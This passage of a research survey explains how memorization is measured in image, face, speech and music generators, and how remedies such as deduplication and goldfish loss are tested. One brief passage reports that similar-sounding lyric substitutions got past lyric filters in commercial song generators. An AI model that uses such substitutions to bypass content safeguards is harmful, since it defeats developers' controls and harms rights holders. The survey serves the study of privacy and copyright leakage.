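Suppose that probability is one in 10,000. With 1,000 training pictures, the expected number of neighbours is 0.1, so the picture is probably alone and the model will tend to copy it. With a million training pictures, the expected number is 100, and the model can produce something new. One model can therefore copy in some regions and produce new pictures in others. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, models copied isolated pictures most, and copying disappeared first in crowded regions as the training set grew.

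Part of this pattern may come from the measurement, which again compares the nearest and second-nearest training pictures. An isolated picture is far from every other training picture, so an output can count as a copy of it without being especially close. Merger and Goldt provide a baseline by plotting unseen pictures the same way. The theory also assumes that training pictures are drawn independently, so it doesn't cover the duplicates that dominated the Stable Diffusion search. A tester should try captions of both duplicated and unusual pictures.

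### Copies of part of a picture

Whole-picture copies are much rarer in newer models trained on data without duplicates, according to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026). Partial copies have proved harder to remove. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted training images from systems including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Webster found that "template verbatims", in which a model reproduces most of a training picture but changes part of it, survived even when developers had removed duplicates.

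For example, a flooring company may advertise its carpets with hundreds of pictures of the same room, each showing a different carpet. Because the pictures differ, a filter for duplicates may keep them all, and the model then trains on the same room hundreds of times.

Whole-picture distance misses many of these copies. If a model copies half of a picture exactly and the other half has a distance of 0.3 from the original, the overall distance is √(0.5 × 0.3²), or about 0.21, which is above the limit of 0.15 used for Stable Diffusion. Using only the most different tile would miss even more copies, since a single new region could put the distance over the limit. Using only the most similar tile would catch the copied half, but it would also match unrelated pictures that both contain a patch of plain sky.

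SSCD has a milder form of the same weakness. In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) show pairs of images that copy the same region but fall on opposite sides of the 0.5 limit because the rest of the picture differs. They labelled images by hand and scored several measures by F1, which combines the share of copies found with the share of flagged images that are copies. SSCD scored 1.000 on whole copies and 0.940 on partial ones.

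They improved on this by using the model's attention scores to locate the copied region. In Stable Diffusion, these scores record how strongly each part of the image depends on each token of the prompt. In the last denoising step, the marker at the end of the prompt normally gets little attention, but it gets a lot in copied regions. Measuring pixel distance mainly in those regions, for images that SSCD had classified as original, raised the F1 score to 0.995. However, pixel distance over the whole image had already raised it to 0.991, so locating the region accounted for little of the gain.

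Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, find the memorized parts of a picture without using attention scores. A model tightly constrains the pixels in a part it has memorized, so changing one sharply lowers the image's probability. But a prompt for a black background also constrains the background pixels, even if they aren't memorized. Kim and Lee therefore measure how tightly the model constrains each pixel with the prompt, then subtract the same measurement without the prompt or from a less-trained version of the model. Pixels where the difference is large are probably memorized.

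They checked the resulting maps against Webster's masks, which mark the regions that stay the same across near-duplicate training pictures. They measured overlap as the area that both the map and the mask mark as copied, divided by the area that either marks.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the whole picture as copied | 0.560 | 0.649 |
| Constraint on each pixel, nothing subtracted | 0.586 | 0.649 |
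| Attention to the end of the prompt | 0.751 | 0.933 |
| Constraint, minus the value without the prompt | 0.899 | 0.943 |
| Constraint, minus the value for a less-trained model | 0.921 | 0.947 |

Without the subtraction, the method is barely better than marking everything. The large advantage over attention scores appears only in the older model. About 85% of the known memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion 2 begin with "Shaw Floors", a flooring brand, so those results mostly concern one company's product pictures. Kim and Lee also chose each method's cutoff to give the best result on the test images, so the maps will probably be somewhat less accurate on new images.

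A copied character usually raises more concern than a copied grey wall, so a test should show which part of an image was copied. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) first score the whole picture and, if it doesn't match a training picture, separately score the main subject and then the background. Their structural similarity measure compares brightness, contrast and pattern at several scales. It took 24 seconds to compare one image with 500 training pictures, while SSCD took more than five minutes.

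They also generated 20 images from each caption and found that a single caption could produce copies of up to 17 different training pictures. A tester who compares each output only with the picture originally paired with the caption will miss the other copies.

Stable Diffusion 3 showed little memorization in the same test, but this is weak evidence that it copies less. The test used 500 captions that had made Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy, and a newer model may have memorized other pictures. Di and colleagues acknowledge this. A fair comparison would need a new search for each model.

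### The usual test for faces

When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an unmistakable picture of him at a distance of more than 0.3 from every training image. The picture was not a copy by their definition, but it could still matter under laws that protect a person's likeness. Maps of copied regions would not detect the likeness either, because the model can vary every pixel while keeping the person recognizable.

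Researchers have studied this kind of identity leakage most closely in synthetic face datasets, which developers generate to train face-recognition systems without using photographs of real people who never agreed to it. Each dataset contains thousands of supposedly invented people, usually with many images of each. If some of them are recognizable as people in the generator's training data, the dataset does not serve its purpose.

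The usual test relies on a recognizer, a network that gives photographs of the same person similar embeddings:

1. Compute an embedding for every synthetic and every real face.
2. Compare pairs of photographs of different people, and set a threshold that only 0.1% of the pairs exceed.
3. Find the most similar real face for each synthetic one.
4. Report the share of synthetic faces whose closest match is above the threshold.

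The 0.1% rate applies to a single comparison, but the third step keeps the best match from a huge number of comparisons. CASIA-WebFace, a common training collection, has about 494,000 photographs. If the 0.1% rate held there, a new face would match about 494 of them by chance, so nearly every synthetic face would look like a leak.

Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, tested nine synthetic datasets with five recognizers and found this problem throughout. The table shows the share of images that the usual test would report as leaks.

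| Synthetic dataset | Real collection | Used to make it? | IResNet18 | TransFace | EdgeFace | Average of five recognizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperFace | CelebA | Yes | 0.3% | 57.4% | 97.4% | 8.8% |
| SynMulti-PIE | CelebA | No | 0.2% | 55.9% | 98.9% | 15.4% |
| HyperFace | CASIA-WebFace | No | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The result for HyperFace and CelebA depends almost entirely on the recognizer. The last column averages the recognizers' similarity scores before applying a threshold, which removes the disagreement but not the false positives. SynMulti-PIE appears to leak more of CelebA than HyperFace does, although only HyperFace's generator was trained on CelebA. All or nearly all images in every synthetic dataset counted as leaks when compared against CASIA-WebFace and another large collection, WebFace4M, whether or not the developers had used those collections.

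Borsukiewicz and colleagues call this "phantom leakage". Some of it could be real, because web collections often include the same celebrities, and a generator may have learned a face from another source. But that could hardly explain every image in a dataset. The closest pairs of different people within CASIA-WebFace also exceeded the threshold, and they resembled each other more than the synthetic faces resembled them.

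### Scaled Overlap

Their alternative, Scaled Overlap, replaces the fixed threshold with the natural resemblance between real people. For each synthetic face, the tester records its similarity to the closest real face. For each real face, the tester records its similarity to the closest face of a different person in the same collection. Then

Scaled Overlap = 100 × probability that a random synthetic face has a closer match than a random real face

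Suppose four real faces have closest-match similarities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and four synthetic faces have 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65. The synthetic face has the closer match in 10 of the 16 possible pairs of one synthetic and one real face, so the score is 62.5.

A score of 50 indicates no leakage. If the synthetic people were newcomers from the same population, their closest matches in the collection would be closer than those of real people half the time, because each real person is also compared only with other people. A score above 50 means the synthetic faces are closer to the real people than newcomers should be. The calculation adapts C_T, the data-copying test for images. Face generators often train on a whole collection, which leaves no held-out examples, so the calculation compares different people within the collection instead.

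The tester can calculate the score for single images or for whole identities. For identities, the tester averages the embeddings of each person's images, rescales each average to length 1 and compares the results. The table shows the three highest scores among datasets that might be leaking and the highest score for a pair with no known connection.

| Synthetic dataset | Real collection | Used to make it? | Image-level score | Identity-level score |
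|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | No | 26.8 | 47.6 |

Every pair with no known connection scored below 50, which the usual test failed to achieve. CemiFace's 93.3 is far outside that range. IDNet's 57.1 is less decisive because it is less than 10 points above the score for IDiff-Face paired with a collection that wasn't used to make it. But other evidence supports a leak in both IDNet and SFace2. Even the tenth-closest synthetic identity was, on average, closer to a real person in CASIA-WebFace than the tenth-closest real identity was.

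The identity-level scores are much higher because averaging removes most of the effect of pose, lighting and expression. A generated image of a real person from an unusual angle may not resemble any photograph of them, but the average of 50 such images can lie very close to the average of the person's real photographs. If only an image-level test had been used, SFace2 and IDNet would have passed.

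A low score doesn't prove that a dataset is safe. Many synthetic faces differ slightly from real ones in a recognizer's output, which lowers the score and can hide leaks. HyperFace scored 14.7 at the image level against WebFace4M, part of its generator's training data. Borsukiewicz and colleagues showed that the score rises in proportion to the share of leaked images. If each leaked image contributed 100, about 41% of HyperFace would have to be leaked images before the score passed 50.

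Labelling errors can also hide leaks. If a real collection lists one person under two names, the test treats those photographs as an extremely close match between different people, which raises the similarity a synthetic face must exceed to count as a leak. The researchers therefore recommend a limit slightly below 50.

### The real photographs in CemiFace

CemiFace's generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, but its identity-level score against that dataset was only 44.4. The leak came from WebFace4M, which was used to train the recognizer that produces the embedding specifying whose face the generator should draw. A tester therefore needs to check the training data of every component, including those that don't produce images.

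When the researchers looked at the closest pairs, they found that some of CemiFace's images were real photographs. Each identity has 55 images, and the last five are copies of one real photograph, so about 50,000 of the dataset's 550,000 images are not synthetic. CemiFace followed an earlier dataset in repeating one image five times to shift the average for each identity, but the earlier dataset repeated a generated image.

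Without those images, the image-level score fell from 53.7 to about 49, and the identity-level score fell from 93.3 to about 89 (the paper gives the new scores as 0.49 and 0.89). The real photographs therefore explain why the image-level score was above 50, but little of the identity leakage.

Neither result shows that the generator memorized these people. The photographs were already in the released files, so the model did not have to produce them. The generated faces may resemble real people because the system received those people's embeddings as input, much as a chatbot can repeat a passage that is already in its prompt. These people are as exposed as they would be through memorization, but the developer would need to change the identities supplied to the generator as well as its training.

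### Looking for individual leaks

An earlier study that covered some of the same datasets reached a more worrying conclusion. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) found leaked training photographs in all six synthetic datasets they tested. They used one recognizer to compare every synthetic image with every photograph in the corresponding training collection, then inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs for each dataset. They reported a pair as a leak only if several observers all agreed.

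DCFace was one of them, and some of its leaks were easy to find among the 100 closest pairs. DCFace had already filtered out images that were too similar to the training data, but evidently not strictly enough. Yet its identity-level Scaled Overlap against CASIA-WebFace is 43.4, below the no-leakage point.

The two results are compatible because Scaled Overlap describes a whole dataset. If 100 images in a dataset of 500,000 were leaks, they would raise the image-level score by at most 0.02, but the people in them would still be exposed. Borsukiewicz and colleagues accept that their score cannot identify individual leaks and that a search followed by visual inspection remains the better way to find them.

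Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel had also noticed the weakness of the usual test. Even with a recognition threshold ten times stricter than 0.1%, almost every synthetic image had a closest match above it, and they warned against treating this as proof of leakage. Many of the closest pairs were useless. Some showed young children, who are hard for both recognizers and people to tell apart, and some contained no face. The researchers discarded these pairs and any others that the observers found unconvincing.

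However, visual inspection alone does not give a false-positive rate. Observers who know they are looking for leaks might also find convincing matches between generated images and a collection the generator was not trained on. A tester could measure how often this happens by mixing in pairs from such a collection without telling the observers which pairs they are.

All these face tests require the real photographs. Many recent synthetic face datasets build on large image models such as Stable Diffusion, whose developers often don't disclose all their training data. A tester then has to establish which collections a generator was trained on before counting an unusually close match as a leak.

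## Testing voices and music

A generated face can resemble a real person because the system received that person's embedding as input, and the same ambiguity affects almost every test of a speech model. Most current speech models take a reference clip, which is a few seconds of somebody speaking, and read any text aloud in that voice. A listener who recognizes an audiobook narrator in the result could be hearing any of three things:

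- The model imitated the narrator from a reference clip that the user supplied. Its weights need not hold anything about the narrator.
- The model recalled the narrator's voice from training (identity leakage).
- The model reproduced a particular recording, including its pauses and the rise and fall of the narrator's pitch.

A tester can often separate these cases by changing the input. If the narrator's voice still appears when the reference clip is missing or comes from somebody else, and few other people sound like the narrator, the model has probably recalled it. Some models can't speak without a clip, and a good model can imitate a stranger from a few seconds of speech. When a model needs a clip, a close imitation is therefore evidence of memorization only if it is closer than the model's imitations of comparable strangers. To detect a copied recording, the tester must make the model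 read the same words as the recording and compare the two versions moment by moment.

Traces of a person can also enter through other inputs. In *Quantifying Source Speaker Leakage in One-to-One Voice Conversion*, Wellington, Liu and Yamagishi (2025) found that when software converts one speaker's recording into another speaker's voice, the output can still carry traces of the first speaker.

### The user's voice in GPT-4o

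OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that during testing the model, which takes in speech and answers in speech, occasionally replied in a voice like the user's own. This imitation is not evidence of memorization, because the model had a sample of the user's voice in its input.

OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices, created with voice actors, and added a classifier that checks the output while the model is speaking. The system blocks the output if the voice doesn't match the chosen preset. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation (a recall of 1.0). Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

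Precision depends on how common deviations are in the test. If half of the test clips were deviations, a precision of 0.96 would mean the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of normal clips. At that rate, about 98% of the alarms would be false if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a deviation. OpenAI accepts that the system may cut off more conversations than necessary when people aren't speaking English.

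Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not measure memorization, because it only compares the output with the approved voice. It would block both a narrator's voice recalled from training and a user's voice imitated on the spot, without distinguishing them. It would allow a preset voice to recite a memorized chapter, and it would allow the preset voices themselves, although the model learned them from real actors. OpenAI scored most of its other audio tests only on the words of the answer, which would not reveal a copied voice.

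### Was this speaker in the training data?

In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed membership inference tests for speech models. They fine-tuned three open models, CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2, on two collections of English sentences read aloud. VCTK covers a range of accents, and British Dialect covers six regional varieties from Britain and Ireland. From each collection, they took 50 speakers, fine-tuned the models on recordings of some of them and kept the rest as controls.

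Their first test asks whether any recordings of a given speaker were in the fine-tuning data:

1. Collect three recordings of the speaker, which don't have to be ones the model trained on.
2. Give the model each recording as the reference clip and ask it to read the transcript of that same recording. Repeat this five times with different random seeds.
3. Join the generated clips into one long recording, and join the real ones in the same way.
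4. Compute an embedding of each long recording with a network that recognizes speakers, and take the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

This is the same calculation as speaker similarity, the usual quality score for imitated voices, except that the tester also runs it on speakers who were not in the training data. The tester supplies a recording of the speaker in both cases, so the recording doesn't favor speakers who were in the training data. The test works only if the model imitates those speakers more closely than the others.

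Cai and colleagues report most results as AUC, the share of member and non-member pairs in which the member scores higher. For example, if three member speakers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and three non-member speakers score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the member scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Guessing would give 0.5.

The lowest AUC in the speaker test was 0.841, for XTTS-v2 on VCTK. CosyVoice2 reached 0.980 on the same collection, and both CosyVoice2 and F5-TTS came close to 1 on British Dialect. More recordings of the speaker also raised the AUC, in one experiment from about 0.87 with a single recording to nearly 1 with seven to nine.

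AUC averages over every possible threshold, but accusing a company of using a voice requires a threshold with few false positives. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test identified 85% of the members for CosyVoice2 on VCTK. This result is only a rough estimate, because the researchers sampled repeatedly from fewer than 50 unseen speakers. On average, each speaker supplied more than 2% of the controls, so one speaker whose voice is unusually easy to imitate could push the false-positive rate well above 1%.

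A high AUC shows that fine-tuning left a detectable trace of the speaker in the weights. It doesn't show that users will hear the speaker's voice without asking for it, because the tester supplied that voice in every prompt. Showing identity leakage would take a further test in which the model produces the voice without being given a clip of that person.

### Aligning two readings of the same sentence

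The second test checks whether one particular recording was in the fine-tuning data. The tester again supplies the recording and its transcript, this time with ten random seeds. The comparison must be more detailed because an embedding made for recognizing speakers discards most of what distinguishes one recording of a person from another. Cai and colleagues therefore used WavLM, a speech network that produces an embedding for each short slice of sound.

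The generated version is seldom the same length as the original, so the slices don't line up. Suppose the original has three slices that sound like "a", "b" and "c", while the model lingers on the first and last sounds and produces "a", "a", "b", "c", "c". Comparing the slices in order, first with first and second with second, finds only one match in three. Dynamic time warping solves this by stretching and squeezing the generated version. It keeps the slices in order and searches for the pairing with the smallest total mismatch:

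total mismatch = sum over all pairs of (1 − cosine similarity of the two slices)

In the example, the method pairs the original "a" with both generated ones and does the same for "c", so all three slices match. When several generated slices pair with one original slice, the method averages them. This gives a similarity for every slice of the original, however long the generated version is.

A small network then turns the sequence of similarities into one score. Averaging the similarities would lose information, since a long run of close matches is stronger evidence than the same number of scattered ones. To train this network, the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the speech model on other speakers, so they knew which recordings were members. An outside tester doing the same must know which base model the product uses, which the speaker test doesn't require.

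The alignment method made a large difference. For CosyVoice2 on VCTK, the AUC was 0.896 with dynamic time warping and 0.697 when the researchers stretched the clip evenly to the right length. Cutting or padding the clip instead gave results close to guessing.

The choice of prompt mattered too. Replacing half of the main words in the transcript with similar-sounding ones lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.837, and supplying only half of the recording or adding noise to it lowered it to between 0.690 and 0.746. A complete reference clip brings the output closer to the original for both members and non-members, but more so for members. In a separate check, it widened the gap between their average similarities from 0.010 to 0.019, which is still too small to interpret without controls.

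Across the models and collections, the AUC for single recordings ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test identified 28% of the training recordings for CosyVoice2 on VCTK.

Some of the non-member recordings came from speakers who were not in the training data, so the test results could have reflected differences between voices rather than between recordings. To rule this out, Cai and colleagues repeated the test using only non-member recordings of speakers who were in the training data. At low false-positive rates, the test performed about as well as before, which is good evidence that the models retained something about individual recordings.

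Fine-tuning only part of CosyVoice2 supports the same conclusion. One part of the model produces a sequence of audio tokens, and the acoustic decoder turns them into a spectrogram.

| Part fine-tuned | AUC for speakers | AUC for recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.980 | 0.896 |
| Token model only | 0.728 | 0.818 |
| Acoustic decoder only | Close to 1 | 0.685 |

The decoder seems to hold most of what the model learned about a person's voice, while the token model seems to hold more of what it learned about how that person read a particular sentence. A low result on one test therefore does not rule out the other kind of leakage.

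### Which voices are most exposed

The researchers also compared recordings with different features, again using CosyVoice2 and VCTK.

| Feature of the recording | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of silence | 0.748 (over 60%) | 0.943 (under 20%) |
| Share of energy above 4 kHz | 0.879 (under 1%) | 0.937 (over 12%) |
| Speech sounds per syllable | 0.852 (under 3) | 0.927 (4 to 4.5) |
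| Length | 0.857 (under 2 seconds) | 0.916 (over 5 seconds) |

Long recordings with little silence and plenty of high-frequency detail, such as the hiss of an "s", were the easiest to identify. The model may have memorized them better, or they may have given the test more to compare. The test could miss a mostly silent recording even if the model had memorized every spoken word. Under either explanation, the person in the recording faces the same risk of being identified.

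At a 1% false-positive rate, the speaker test identified 88% of the men in the training data and 83% of the women, a small difference given so few speakers. All three models leaked more about speakers in British Dialect than in VCTK. Cai and colleagues suggest that distinctive accents leave clearer traces, but the collections also differ in other ways, including the number of recordings used for fine-tuning (3,000 and 5,000).

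All of these results concern fine-tuning, in which a model trains for a long time on a small collection. For CosyVoice2, the AUC for single recordings rose from 0.692 after 2,500 steps to 0.924 after 100,000. Initial training uses far more speech, so each recording has less influence on the weights, and a typical speaker may leave much weaker traces. A popular audiobook that appears many times in the data could be an exception.

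There is very little evidence on initial training. Cai and colleagues describe the privacy risks of speech generators as underexplored. The closest earlier work they found needed access to a model's internals and included only limited experiments on older speech systems that took no reference clip. An AUC of 0.9 after fine-tuning therefore can't be used as an estimate for a narrator whose audiobooks were in a model's initial training data.

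### Searching for copied sounds

For sound effects and music, testers mostly generate many clips and search the training data for close matches, as they do with images. Bralios, Wichern and colleagues did this in *Generation or Replication* (2023) for TANGO, a diffusion model that turns captions into ten-second clips of everyday sounds. Its training set, AudioCaps, has about 45,000 clips, few enough to search completely.

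They generated one clip from each training caption and compared it with the training set in two ways. The first used coarse spectrograms, and the second used embeddings from CLAP, a network trained to match sounds with descriptions. Some sounds, such as steady noise, resemble almost everything, so the researchers adjusted each similarity using 1,000 unrelated clips:

adjusted similarity = similarity to the training clip − 0.5 × average similarity to the five closest unrelated clips

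If a clip of rain has a similarity of 0.9 to one training clip and 0.8 to unrelated clips, its adjusted score is 0.5. A distinctive pattern of barks with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 scores 0.6, so it ranks higher as a possible copy.

Each search flagged 2,278 pairs, which the researchers checked by hand. They counted a pair as a copy only if the two clips shared a complex pattern with nearly identical timing and frequency, which excluded constant tones and steady noise. About a dozen pairs from each search qualified. Bralios and colleagues put the rate at roughly 5 to 10 copies per 10,000 clips, but even if the two searches found entirely different copies, the total would be about two dozen among 45,000 clips, or only about 5 per 10,000.

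To check that their searches could find copies, they trained two more versions of the model on smaller sets. With 1,000 training clips, more than 90% of the outputs were almost identical to a training clip, and both searches detected the copying. With 5,000 clips, they examined the 178 closest pairs from each search. The spectrogram search found 31 copies and the CLAP search found 28, but only 2 copies were found by both.

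This small overlap means each search missed most of the copies the other found. If the searches had been independent, an overlap of 2 would imply several hundred copies in total, most of which neither search found. That estimate is probably too high, because the spectrogram search favours sounds with the same timing and CLAP favours sounds with the same meaning, so they tend to find different copies. But the rate of 5 to 10 per 10,000 for the full model is best read as a minimum.

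The AudioCaps training set also contained 257 clips in groups of duplicates, such as the same introductory sound from different videos. The researchers found no copies of these clips in the generated audio, although text and image models usually copy duplicates most. This is weak evidence that sound models behave differently, because there were so few duplicates.

### Listening to the closest matches

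Stability AI checked two of its sound generators by searching for outputs that closely matched the training data and listening to them. Evans, Parker and colleagues (2024) tested the first in *Stable Audio Open*. They used CLAP to find repeated recordings among the model's 486,492 training recordings. They generated clips from the descriptions of these repeats and from 11,000 random training prompts, then listened to the 50 outputs closest to the training data. They found no memorization beyond simple, well-defined sounds such as a storm or a 1,000-hertz tone.

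The second check covered Stable Audio 2, which produces music tracks of up to 4 minutes 45 seconds. In *Long-Form Music Generation with Latent Diffusion*, Evans, Zukowski and colleagues (2024) used 5,566 prompts from repeated training recordings and 586 from outside the training data. They again listened to the 50 closest matches and found no copies.

These checks suggest that frequent copying of whole recordings is unlikely, but they could easily have missed rare copies. If Stable Audio Open copied at the rate reported for TANGO, the 11,000 random prompts would have produced 5 to 11 copies. The listeners would have heard them only if CLAP had ranked them among the closest 50. In the TANGO study, fewer than 1% of the pairs that CLAP flagged were copies, although the very closest pairs may have included a larger share.

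*Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (Messina, Ronchini and colleagues, 2025) later tested Stable Audio Open where copying was most likely. The researchers divided 6,000 of the model's training recordings into groups of similar sounds and chose 60 from the most crowded parts of those groups. Clips generated from their descriptions had an average CLAP similarity of 0.69 to the training recordings, and one followed its original almost moment by moment. But the average is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unseen recordings of the same kinds of sound would be, and it doesn't show how many of the 60 were copied.

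Few developers of music generators publish such checks, though *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* names the song generator YuE as an exception among major releases. Outsiders often can't search for copies, because many developers don't disclose their training data. In the tutorial's tables, the data for 43 of the 105 entries is undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web.

### Matching a tune

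A search based on the overall sound may miss a melody copied in a new performance. Copying music can also have legal consequences. In July 2026, the Munich court that had ruled on ChatGPT's lyrics found that the song generator Suno had infringed copyright in six compositions. The tutorial describes the judgment as not yet final.

If the music exists as notation, a tester can compare melodies in much the same way as text. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* uses a score based on the number of edits needed to turn one melody into another:

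melody similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the melody)

A tester can ignore the key by writing each note as a step up or down from the previous one. The melodies +2, +2, +1, +2 and +2, +2, −1, +2 then differ by one edit in four steps, so their similarity is 0.75. Scales and stock phrases will match by chance, so the tester also needs similarity scores for unseen songs in the same style.

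Audio recordings are harder to compare. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, tested several search methods on their own generator, MixAudio. MixAudio takes one or two seconds of an instrument, sometimes with accompaniment from the same track, and produces a new part for that instrument. They generated 497 parts using inputs from training tracks and 497 using inputs from unseen tracks, then searched the training set for matches.

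Two of the searches, musicDNA and CLEWS, used networks that recognize the same composition in different performances. Two others used general audio embeddings, one of them CLAP. The researchers set each search's threshold so that it flagged about 5% of the parts made from the inputs of unseen tracks. Three of the researchers listened to all 171 parts that at least one search had flagged, without knowing which search had flagged each one, and confirmed 32 copies. The researchers then ran two audio-token comparison tests on the same 171 parts, modelled on tests that the developers of MusicGen and MusicLM had used.

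| Method | Parts flagged | Confirmed copies among them (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| musicDNA | 59 | 29 |
| CLEWS | 60 | 22 |
| CLAP | 56 | 1 |
| MusicLM-style token test | 34 | 1 |
| MusicGen-style token test | 4 | 0 |

CLAP found only one of the 32, and Stability AI used this kind of embedding to choose which clips to listen to. That makes Stability AI's clean results less reassuring, although single instrument parts may be harder to match with CLAP than whole tracks.

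The comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers developed the best method, musicDNA, and did the listening themselves. The count of 32 leaves out any copy that all four searches missed, which favours the methods that helped to choose the 171 parts. None of the copies was a melody played with a different sound, so the test doesn't show how well any method would find one.

Most of the 32 matches may not have come from memory either. In 31 cases, the matching training recording was a duplicate of the one that supplied the prompt, so the model could have imitated its input. Only one case clearly pointed to the training data. Given the same inputs, the model produced that copy again in all eight further attempts, but it never did so when the researchers removed the accompaniment. Removing an input can thus show what triggers a copy, as well as whether the model imitated that input.

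### Lyrics as a prompt

Some song generators block requests that contain known lyrics, but a filter that matches words can't detect a copied melody or voice, and it can miss lyrics that only sound the same. *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which YuE reproduced existing songs when given their lyrics. Similar-sounding words, such as "Bob's confetti" for "mom's spaghetti", also worked and got past filters in commercial products. OpenAI took a broader approach with GPT-4o. It added filters that detect music in the output and, in an early trial of voice mode, instructed the model not to sing.

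Vohra and colleagues studied what lyrics alone can elicit from ACE-Step 1.5, an open song generator, without fine-tuning it. They gave it the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs, 20 from each of 100 artists, after disguising any mention of the artist's own name. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the artist from the model's internal embeddings of the lyrics. The classifier was right 34.4% of the time, compared with 8.5% for one based on word counts and 1% for guessing.

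Some of this information reached the generated songs. A classifier using only audio embeddings identified the artist 10.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the original recordings. Genre explains part of that result, since a country lyric tends to produce a country song, but the classifier still did better than chance among artists of the same genre.

The researchers also used CLEWS to check whether the generated songs resembled the originals as compositions. When ACE-Step first wrote its own description of the song from the lyrics, the original was among the ten songs closest to the generated one, out of 2,000, 5.5% of the time. This fell to 2.2% without the description, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. In informal listening, songs made with a description were closer to the originals in melody and structure, but often had a different kind of voice or different instruments.

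These results suggest, but don't establish, that the model memorized some of the songs. ACE-Step's training data are undocumented, so Vohra and colleagues chose popular songs from before 2025 that the model had probably trained on. Lyrics also constrain a tune through their rhythm and line lengths, so the model might produce a tune a little like the original even for a song it hadn't trained on. A stronger test would add songs that the same artists released after the model was trained. If the model matched those originals just as often, the resemblance would come from the lyrics and not from memorization.

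## Checking whether a remedy removed the copies

Developers can act against copying at every stage, from cleaning the training data to filtering the model's answers. Some remedies reduce what the model memorizes, while others leave the weights unchanged and make the copies harder to extract. Both kinds can lower the score on a memorization test, so the tester has to find out whether the model memorized less or the copies only became harder to extract.

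### Removing duplicates

Since repetition makes memorization more likely, developers usually start by deleting repeated text. One method deletes any string of 50 tokens that occurs more than once, and another deletes whole documents that closely resemble others. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), each method cut memorization about tenfold. Quality usually stays the same or improves, and training needs less computation.

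Carlini and colleagues tested the same models on passages grouped by how often they had appeared in the original data. Removing duplicates helped for passages with up to about 100 copies but not for those with more, perhaps because deduplication missed some near-duplicates.

Near-duplicates survive because every deletion rule has a cutoff. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted artificial 100-token passages in books, ten copies of each, and fine-tuned a model on the books. A membership inference test had an AUC of 0.90 when the copies were identical, 0.87 when nine of the ten had four tokens replaced, and 0.59 when a passage was planted only once. If each successive block of 25 tokens contains one replacement, an altered copy never shares more than 48 tokens in a row with the original, so a rule that deletes matches of 50 or more tokens would miss it.

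Such near-duplicates are common. In the Pile, a widely used training collection, almost 30% of the repeated sequences had at least one near-duplicate with four or fewer changed tokens. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), later research found that a copy with 10% of its text changed has 60–80% of the effect of an exact copy.

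Deduplication also does little to reduce memorization of rare items. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared models trained with and without particular documents. Deduplication mostly didn't affect the documents whose presence made the most difference, possibly because they had no duplicates to delete.

A developer can check a remedy by prompting the old and new models with the passages that were most repeated in the original data, and with some unusual ones. This is a better check than searching the cleaned data with the same rule that cleaned it, which will find no duplicates whatever the model has memorized.

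### Leaving tokens out of the loss

In ordinary training, every token of a passage counts towards the loss. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them in that passage. Whether a token is skipped depends on the tokens just before it. The same tokens are therefore skipped each time a passage repeats, and the model can't learn them by seeing the passage again.

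*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) trained "Goldfish" models with up to 8 billion parameters, leaving out 2% of tokens during training. The test gave each model 50 tokens from a book and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original. It used Rouge-L, which measures the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order, even with other tokens in between. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 out of 1 on most passages, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The Goldfish models' benchmark scores were about as good as those of the ordinary models.

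*Apertus* credits this loss with keeping its models' scores on repeated passages close to their scores on unrelated books. It also reports signs that passages introduced in the first 9 trillion tokens of training left a stronger trace than those introduced in the next 3 trillion. Test passages should therefore come from all stages of training.

The method also works on much larger models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used a stricter version, which skips half the tokens, to further train models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Exact copying fell to about the level of control text, though it rose slightly for the larger model, probably because that model had already memorized the skipped tokens during its initial training.

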